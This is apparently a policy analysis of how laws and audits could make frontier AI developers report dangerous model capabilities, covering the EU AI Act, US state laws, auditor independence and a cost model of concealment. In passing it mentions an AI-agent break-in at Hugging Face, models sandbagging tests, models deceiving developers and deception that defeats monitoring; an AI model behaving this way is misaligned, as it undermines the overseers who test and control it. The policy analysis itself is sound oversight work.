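Companies that signed the Code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, followed by a final report explaining its root cause.

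The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the Code requires developers to report even if no one was hurt. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, so a report would have been due by July 25. But the Commission could not enforce the duty until August. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or development before they go on the market. That could exclude the unreleased model that did most of the damage, though not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

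The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test most new models. It recommends giving them at least 20 business days to do so before release and, where security allows, access to the model's reasoning and to a version with few safeguards. A developer can skip these tests if the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough or, according to CSIS, if the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The developer makes the initial decision about whether an exception applies, much as employers in New York City decide whether the hiring law covers their software.

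Unlike the city's officials, the Commission has strong powers to check such a judgment. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let it demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

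The Commission can also impose these fines for incomplete or misleading answers. If it asks a company for all its test results on biological weapons, leaving some out is itself a breach. Unlike a patent examiner who asks about an inventor's preferred method, the Commission can check the answer by testing the model. Such testing works better for models on the European market than for those a developer uses only internally.

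By December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to show how readily it will use them. The FDA has never imposed the large fines available to it over clinical trials, which is a reason for caution about expecting the Commission to use its own powers.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has taken a much lighter approach. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may have to start work before they have standards to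 audit against.

The accord's commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline owes no fine. If it falsely tells the public it kept them, federal or state officials could still try to sue it for deception, as California has sued OpenAI over its assurances about secure testing.

The companies may also comply because the government can hurt them in other ways. According to CSIS, the administration created a voluntary program in June 2026 for giving officials early access to new models. The same month, it used export controls to block people who were not U.S. citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fear of such measures could make a company keep its promises. But officials decide whether to use them, and an incomplete disclosure doesn't automatically trigger them.

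### Federal bills and preemption

Bills in Congress would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give the regulator something like the permit that California used against Cruise. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could also see internal models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law by December 4, 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

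The administration wants to override state AI laws. According to CSIS, an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge these laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding. An executive order alone can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to preempt it by passing a statute that displaces it, or a court would have to strike it down. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and then dropped it. In March 2026, the White House recommended a light national law that would displace state ones.

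The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and definitions, so a developer can probably write one framework for all three. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation, but that is a weak complaint about these laws. They differ mainly in their deadlines, registration rules and audits, so a federal law limited to what they have in common would drop Illinois's audits, which give an outsider the best chance to check what a developer says.

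Congress could reduce duplicate paperwork without displacing the state laws. New York's office can let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least equivalent, as long as they send copies to the state. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but accepts only federal rules that also require independent audits.

There is still a good case for a federal regulator, which could build expertise that few states can afford. But making it the only enforcer would be dangerous. If Congress displaced the state laws and a later administration stopped enforcing the federal one, as the Treasury did with company ownership reports, no state could step in.

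The four designs differ most in who can check a developer's account and what a breach can cost:

| Design | Trigger | Verification | Enforcer | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, a new model's release, or a quarterly deadline for internal-use summaries | A public register of large developers, but no audits | The Attorney General; DIGIT for registration | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for not registering |
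| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus an annual audit from 2028 | An independent auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | The Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident, or the release of a model that is above 10²⁵ operations or that the AI Office designates | Outside evaluators for most new models; the Commission's own document requests and tests | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
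| White House accord | The deadline of December 31, 2026 | Outside auditors whom the companies hire | Nobody under the accord itself | None under the accord itself |

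## What the cases show about designing a duty to report dangerous capabilities

No American law in force in December 2026 makes an AI developer tell officials promptly that a test has revealed a dangerous capability. California's developers owe reports after certain incidents, when they release a model and, for internal use, usually every three months. Legislators who want to add a duty to report dangerous capabilities can learn from how other disclosure duties fared:

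| Duty | What weakened it | Who could see a breach | Who could act | What a breach cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best mode | Congress removed the penalty | Accused infringers until 2011; almost nobody since | Courts until 2011; now only examiners, before they grant the patent | The affected patent claims until 2011; nothing after grant since then |
| Clinical trial results | The FDA never used its fines | Anyone, through a public registry | The FDA | Usually nothing, sometimes a warning letter |
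| Chemical hazards | Companies did not have to test, and EPA was slow to use their reports | Company staff, and lawyers who obtained the files | EPA | $10.25 million for DuPont, more than 20 years late |
| Conflict minerals | A court struck down the label, and SEC staff stopped seeking enforcement of due diligence | Few people outside the company | The SEC | Nothing, in practice, for skipping due diligence |
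| Company ownership | The Treasury exempted American companies | Investigators, if they already suspected something | The federal government | Nothing for American companies |
| Hiring audits | Employers judged whether the law covered them, and the city waited for complaints | Mostly the employer | New York City | In theory, up to $1,500 per violation per day |
| Crash reports | Little, in Cruise's case | Cruise's staff, and officials who saw the video | Several regulators, and prosecutors | A suspended permit and about $2.1 million |
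| California's frontier AI law | A narrow definition of an incident, and no routine inspections | Mostly the developer's staff | The Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |

Missing trial results were the easiest breaches to detect, but the FDA never fined anyone for them. A best mode left out of a patent was much harder to find, but until 2011 accused infringers had a strong reason to look for one. Cruise faced officials who could both get the evidence and suspend its permit. These cases are not a random sample, so they can show how a duty fails but not how often that happens.

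### Where AI is different

An inventor must disclose an invention to get a patent, and the government can refuse or revoke the patent if the inventor doesn't. An AI developer can generally train a model and use it internally without anyone's approval, so hiding a capability has to carry some other penalty.

Capabilities are also harder to establish than most of the facts that older duties covered. A laboratory can measure the lead in a paint sample, but what a model does in a test depends partly on how skillfully testers prompt it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, notes that the worst result testers find is only a lower limit on the harm a model could do. A model may also deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that reports nothing may have honestly missed a dangerous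 capability, and an enforcer would struggle to prove otherwise.

The facts also change faster for AI systems than for chemicals. A chemical that causes tumors in rats will keep causing them, but a developer can make an AI system more dangerous without training a new model, for instance by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter.

Finally, some reports would be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help someone else do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish only high-level or redacted summaries about their internal models and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. This is sensible, but the public couldn't then catch what officials overlook, as reporters did with DuPont's studies of GenX. Much more would therefore depend on the officials who receive the reports.

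### A trigger based on capability

A duty that applies only after someone has been hurt comes too late for a capability that could kill thousands. The chemical reporting rule avoids this problem because it depends on what a company knows. The state AI laws mostly require a report only after harm occurs. It is unclear whether California's law covered the Hugging Face break-in, although state officials concluded that it did not. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report a loss of control, or a model's deception of its developer, even if no harm resulted. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in Congress on June 25, that would go further by requiring developers to report the dangerous capabilities themselves.

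The main drawback is vagueness. Evidence of a capability is a matter of degree, as is the "substantial risk" that chemical companies must report. An AI law could copy EPA by naming specific results that developers must always report and keeping a general duty for other evidence. For example, it could require a report whenever novices using the model complete twice as many steps of a standard laboratory exercise as novices using a search engine. The general duty would still produce some trivial reports, but they would come from a handful of large developers rather than a whole industry.

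The deadline should run from the test result, not from the model's release. A report due at release gives staff a reason to rush the assessment and leaves out models that the company never releases. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that regular reports avoid the rush. But a quarterly report could arrive almost three months after the discovery, so a law would need to require both a short notice within days of a serious result and a regular statement that nothing else is reportable.

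### A minimum duty to test

Like the rules on lead paint and chemicals, AI laws can give people a reason not to look for hazards. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the duty to report is triggered only by a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a developer gains by skipping them or doing them badly. New York City's hiring law avoids this by requiring the employers it covers to commission an audit.

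A testing requirement can become a formality. Most companies that traced their minerals in 2015 reported that they could not determine the origin. A developer could likewise ask a model a few easy questions with its safety filters on and report that it found nothing. Listing exact tests in the law would not help for long, because new models would soon make them outdated.

A better duty would specify the conditions of the test. It could require the developer to test a version of the model without its safeguards, use experts in the relevant field, and give them a minimum amount of time and computing power. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own methods instead of only checking the ones the company selected. This would make it riskier for a developer to rely on a weak test, since an auditor might find what the test missed.

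### What an auditor needs to see

California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to have an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment". Even where a law does require an audit, the word can cover anything from a short test of one model to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels:

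| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks or months with one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | Several months, with samples of test logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | Careless testing, and selective reporting of favorable results | Sophisticated fraud and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
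| 3: High | Several years of access to all models and to internal messages about safety | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous checks of computing hardware, and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

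Suppose a developer runs 40 safety tests and leaves one alarming result out of its report. A level 1 auditor might rediscover the capability, but would mostly rely on the company's account of what its staff had found. A level 2 auditor who checked the logs of ten tests at random would have a one-in-four chance of picking the omitted test, provided the developer had left it on the list of tests. A level 3 auditor could also read staff messages about the result.

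The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 its authors thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Many of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more auditing, but they openly acknowledge what the cheaper audits would miss.

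Developers can reasonably worry that auditors will leak their secrets or expose a model to theft. Companies negotiating a merger handle a similar problem by letting a small team read confidential files in a controlled environment. Technology that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

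### Who pays the auditor

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. It had been paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues explain that Andersen was auditing work it had helped design, and that its staff had reason to keep the client satisfied. Congress responded by limiting the consulting auditors could do and creating a board to inspect them. But companies continued to pay for their own audits, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors completing checklists in ways that could miss serious problems.

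An experiment in India tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to study 473 of these factories. Half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

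Under the old system, 29 percent of the audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors made up the numbers. The new system cut false passes by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The factories then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

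Gujarat's old audit system had rules that looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Illinois has similar rules for AI auditors. It also requires the lead auditor to sign the report, a practice that has improved financial audits, according to Brundage and colleagues. But developers there will still choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did.

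The White House accord is looser. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, but that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is a good one, even though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modeled on the board that inspects financial auditors.

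A regulator could copy the Gujarat reform by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a levy on developers. This might not work as well for AI. Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package and cannot say how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than measuring what a model can do, so if a second auditor got a different result, that would not necessarily show that the first had cheated. There are also few people to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and many experts in the field own shares in AI companies. They want alternatives to client payment but don't recommend a particular one, because there is so little evidence. Still, the Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence than anything in favor of letting developers choose their own auditors.

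### More than one enforcer

If only one official can enforce a duty, that official can make it ineffective by not enforcing it. For years the FDA did not enforce the duty to report trial results, and the Treasury went further with the duty to report company ownership. Federal and state officials could each act against Cruise, so it could not rely on one regulator's inaction.

More enforcers also mean more paperwork and possibly conflicting demands. Private lawsuits would be the most disruptive, since a rival could sue mainly to search a developer's files, as critics accused Dell of doing with its best mode defense. Giving the same powers to a federal regulator and to state attorneys general would avoid most of these problems. But they would need separate sources of information, because several agencies relying on the same misleading summary are no more likely to discover the truth than one.

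### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. They also point out that ordinary whistleblower laws are a poor fit for AI because they protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, and the risks that worried Kokotajlo and others were not illegal.

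A duty to report dangerous capabilities would partly fix this, because hiding the capability would itself break the law. An engineer who revealed a concealed test result would then be reporting a violation. She would still need protection if she reasonably but mistakenly believed the result was reportable. The duty's protections should also cover contractors, whom California's law leaves out, because they may be the only outsiders who know a disclosure is false. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about the people and companies that supply training data.

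Legal protection may not be enough to get employees to report. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the two events were unrelated, and outsiders have no good way to tell. Employees who expect to lose such a dispute may stay quiet. A reward could persuade them to report, but its size depends on the fine. Ten percent of a $1 million fine is $100,000, about a twentieth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

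Rewards could also encourage false accusations, or tempt people to delay reporting a violation while the potential reward grows. Paying only for original information that leads to a penalty, and reducing the payment if they delay, would limit both problems. A developer might also become more secretive with its own staff, which would be a loss if safety researchers could no longer see each other's results. Illinois has a cheaper measure that avoids this secrecy. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, developers must summarize their employees' concerns for officers and directors every quarter, so directors will find it harder to claim later that they weren't told.

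### Sanctions that grow with the company

DuPont's record fine was small beside its profits from the chemical it had kept quiet about. A fixed maximum fine becomes weaker as a company grows, while a maximum set as a percentage of revenue, like the European Union's 3 percent, rises with it. The power to stop a release can be stronger still, as Cruise's loss of its permit showed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

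Very large penalties can backfire. Before *Therasense*, patent applicants overwhelmed examiners with documents because one proven omission could make a whole patent unenforceable. Officials may also hesitate to impose a penalty that seems disproportionate. The percentage fine should therefore apply only to developers that knowingly conceal a result, and late reports should carry a much smaller fine. Control over releases would not deter a developer that wants to keep its best model for itself. A regulator would also need the power to restrict internal use, and inspectors or auditors inside the company to check that the developer complies.

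### A recipient that can use the report

DuPont reported the dangers of GenX, and the reports sat in EPA's files for years. Arnold and Llerena fear that AI reports will also sit in files if they go to a state agency with little authority, and they criticize state laws that restrict sharing of internal-use assessments. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report, so an agency there may receive only part of the document.

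If the recipient of a report lacks expertise, it ends up trusting the company. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The federal aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts. In an internal survey, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator said they felt undue pressure from management.

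Governments can rarely match what AI companies pay experts. New York's solution of charging developers for the cost of its office seems the most practical. A law should also give officials a deadline to respond to reports, which section 8(e) never gave EPA. A deadline would protect the public and spare the developer an open-ended wait.

Collecting reports on dangerous capabilities in one government file would make that file worth stealing. Officials could reduce the risk of theft by keeping only short notices and reading the most sensitive evidence on the developer's premises. They would then depend on the developer to preserve that evidence, so the law would have to penalize destroying it.

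### A safe harbour with a time limit

A company that has missed a deadline may decide that staying silent is safer than admitting it. EPA's 1991 amnesty brought in thousands of overdue chemical studies because it limited what companies would have to pay. Arnold and Llerena suggest a milder form of protection, letting developers combine or anonymize some reports so that a company isn't singled out for looking for a problem and finding one.

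Leniency can also encourage delay, as it does when sponsors of clinical trials wait for a letter from the FDA before posting their results. A safe harbour for AI developers should therefore end when officials or auditors first ask about the unreported result. It should cover only late reporting, not any harm the model causes in the meantime.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend another kind of safe harbour, which would protect outside researchers who test models in good faith from legal action by the developer. It would make hidden capabilities easier to discover once a model is on sale, though it would not help a developer that wants to confess.

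### Power to update the thresholds

California's law may already fail to cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models because they took less computing power to train than legislators expected. Bommasani and colleagues had advised governments to plan for this by allowing the measure to be replaced, as well as the threshold number. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses performance instead of computing power, and counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best model on a broad set of general benchmarks. Outsiders can test a released model's performance more easily than they can estimate its training compute, but they can't test a model they have no access to.

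A regulator can update a definition faster than a legislature can, but the Treasury used its power over definitions to exempt almost every company that owed an ownership report. The formal conditions Congress had placed on that power did not prevent this. A safer design would let the regulator add models and capabilities to the duty but leave removals to the legislature. Some outdated requirements would then survive for years, but that would be less harmful than losing the whole duty in a month.

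### A dangerous result before a release

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue is about to release a model when a test shows that the model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. The law requires a report within ten days. Reporting would delay the release by six weeks, two for officials to review the result and four to add the safeguards they ask for. Each week of delay costs $20 million in profit, so the developer gains $120 million by staying silent. If the concealment is discovered, the developer loses $100 million in business from customers who no longer trust it. These numbers are invented, and they leave out conscience, which might lead many developers to report anyway.

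The expected loss from silence is the expected fine plus the expected damage to reputation, or *d* × *e* × *S* + *d* × *R*. In the starting case, the chance of detection (*d*) is 10 percent, and an enforcer who learns of the breach has a 50 percent chance of winning a case (*e*). The fine is capped at $1 million (*S*), and the damage to reputation is $100 million (*R*). The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million + 0.1 × $100 million, or about $10 million, of which the expected fine is only $50,000.

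In a stronger design, staff who are protected and rewarded for reporting reveal the result 20 percent of the time, and an independent auditor finds it 50 percent of the time. If these chances are independent, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. The maximum fine is 3 percent of revenue, or $300 million, and a second enforcer raises the chance of a successful case to 80 percent.

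| Design | Chance of detection | Chance of enforcement | Fine | Expected loss from silence | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap | 10% | 50% | $1 million | $10 million | No |
| Better detection only | 60% | 50% | $1 million | $60 million | No |
| Larger fine only | 10% | 50% | $300 million | $25 million | No |
| Better detection and larger fine | 60% | 50% | $300 million | $150 million | Yes |
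| The same, with a second enforcer | 60% | 80% | $300 million | $204 million | Yes |
| The same, but with a lenient auditor | 28% | 80% | $300 million | $95 million | No |

Under the $1 million cap, the developer would profit from staying silent even if detection and punishment were certain, because it would gain $120 million and lose $101 million. A second enforcer would add only about $30,000 to the expected loss, so it would bring little except extra cost. Better auditing would not persuade this developer to report either, although the state might still learn about the capability from the auditor.

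With the larger fine, whether silence is more profitable than disclosure depends on the auditor's independence. The lenient auditor in the last row finds the result only 10 percent of the time, perhaps because it wants the developer to hire it again. The chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent, and silence is again more profitable. A level 2 audit costs about $1 million, very little compared with the sums at stake.

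The second enforcer does not change the answer in the table, because detection and the larger fine are already enough. It would matter if the first enforcer were as reluctant as the FDA, because without a second there would be no chance of a fine, and the expected loss would fall to the $60 million in lost business. It would also matter if customers did not care about the concealment. The expected loss would then be $90 million with one enforcer and $144 million with two, and only the $144 million would exceed the gain from silence.

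Slow reviews could make the whole design fail. If officials took eight weeks to review the result instead of two, reporting would cost the developer $240 million, more than the $204 million it expects to lose by hiding the result.

Stronger penalties for hiding a result also give the developer more reason not to test. Suppose it thinks a test has a 30 percent chance of revealing something reportable. Under the cap, testing and hiding any bad result costs it about $3 million on average. Under the stronger design, it would have to report a bad result, so testing would cost it $36 million on average. It can avoid that cost by skipping the test, unless the law requires it. An auditor will easily notice if required results are missing. With a 90 percent chance of detection, an 80 percent chance of enforcement and the same $300 million fine, skipping a required test would cost $216 million on average.

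The safe harbour matters if the developer hides the result and then reconsiders after the deadline. Confessing would give officials the proof, so the developer would face an expected fine of $240 million (80 percent of $300 million) plus the $120 million cost of delay, for a total of $360 million. Staying silent costs $204 million. If the law cut the fine for a voluntary late report to $10 million, confessing would cost $130 million and be cheaper than silence. But if the developer could still claim the reduced fine after an auditor had asked for the result, staying silent from the start would cost only about $65 million, and the developer would have no reason to report on time.

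A longer public safety framework would not change any of the numbers for this developer. The power to update thresholds also makes no difference if the law already covers the model. It does matter if the model falls just below the computing threshold, because the developer then owes no report and the size of the fine is irrelevant.

Tying the fine to revenue becomes more important as the developer grows. If its revenue, the cost of delay and the damage to its reputation all grew fivefold, the gain from silence would be $600 million. A fine of 3 percent of revenue would rise to $1.5 billion, and the expected loss to $1.02 billion. If the law instead capped the fine at $300 million, the expected loss would be only $444 million, and the developer would be better off saying nothing.
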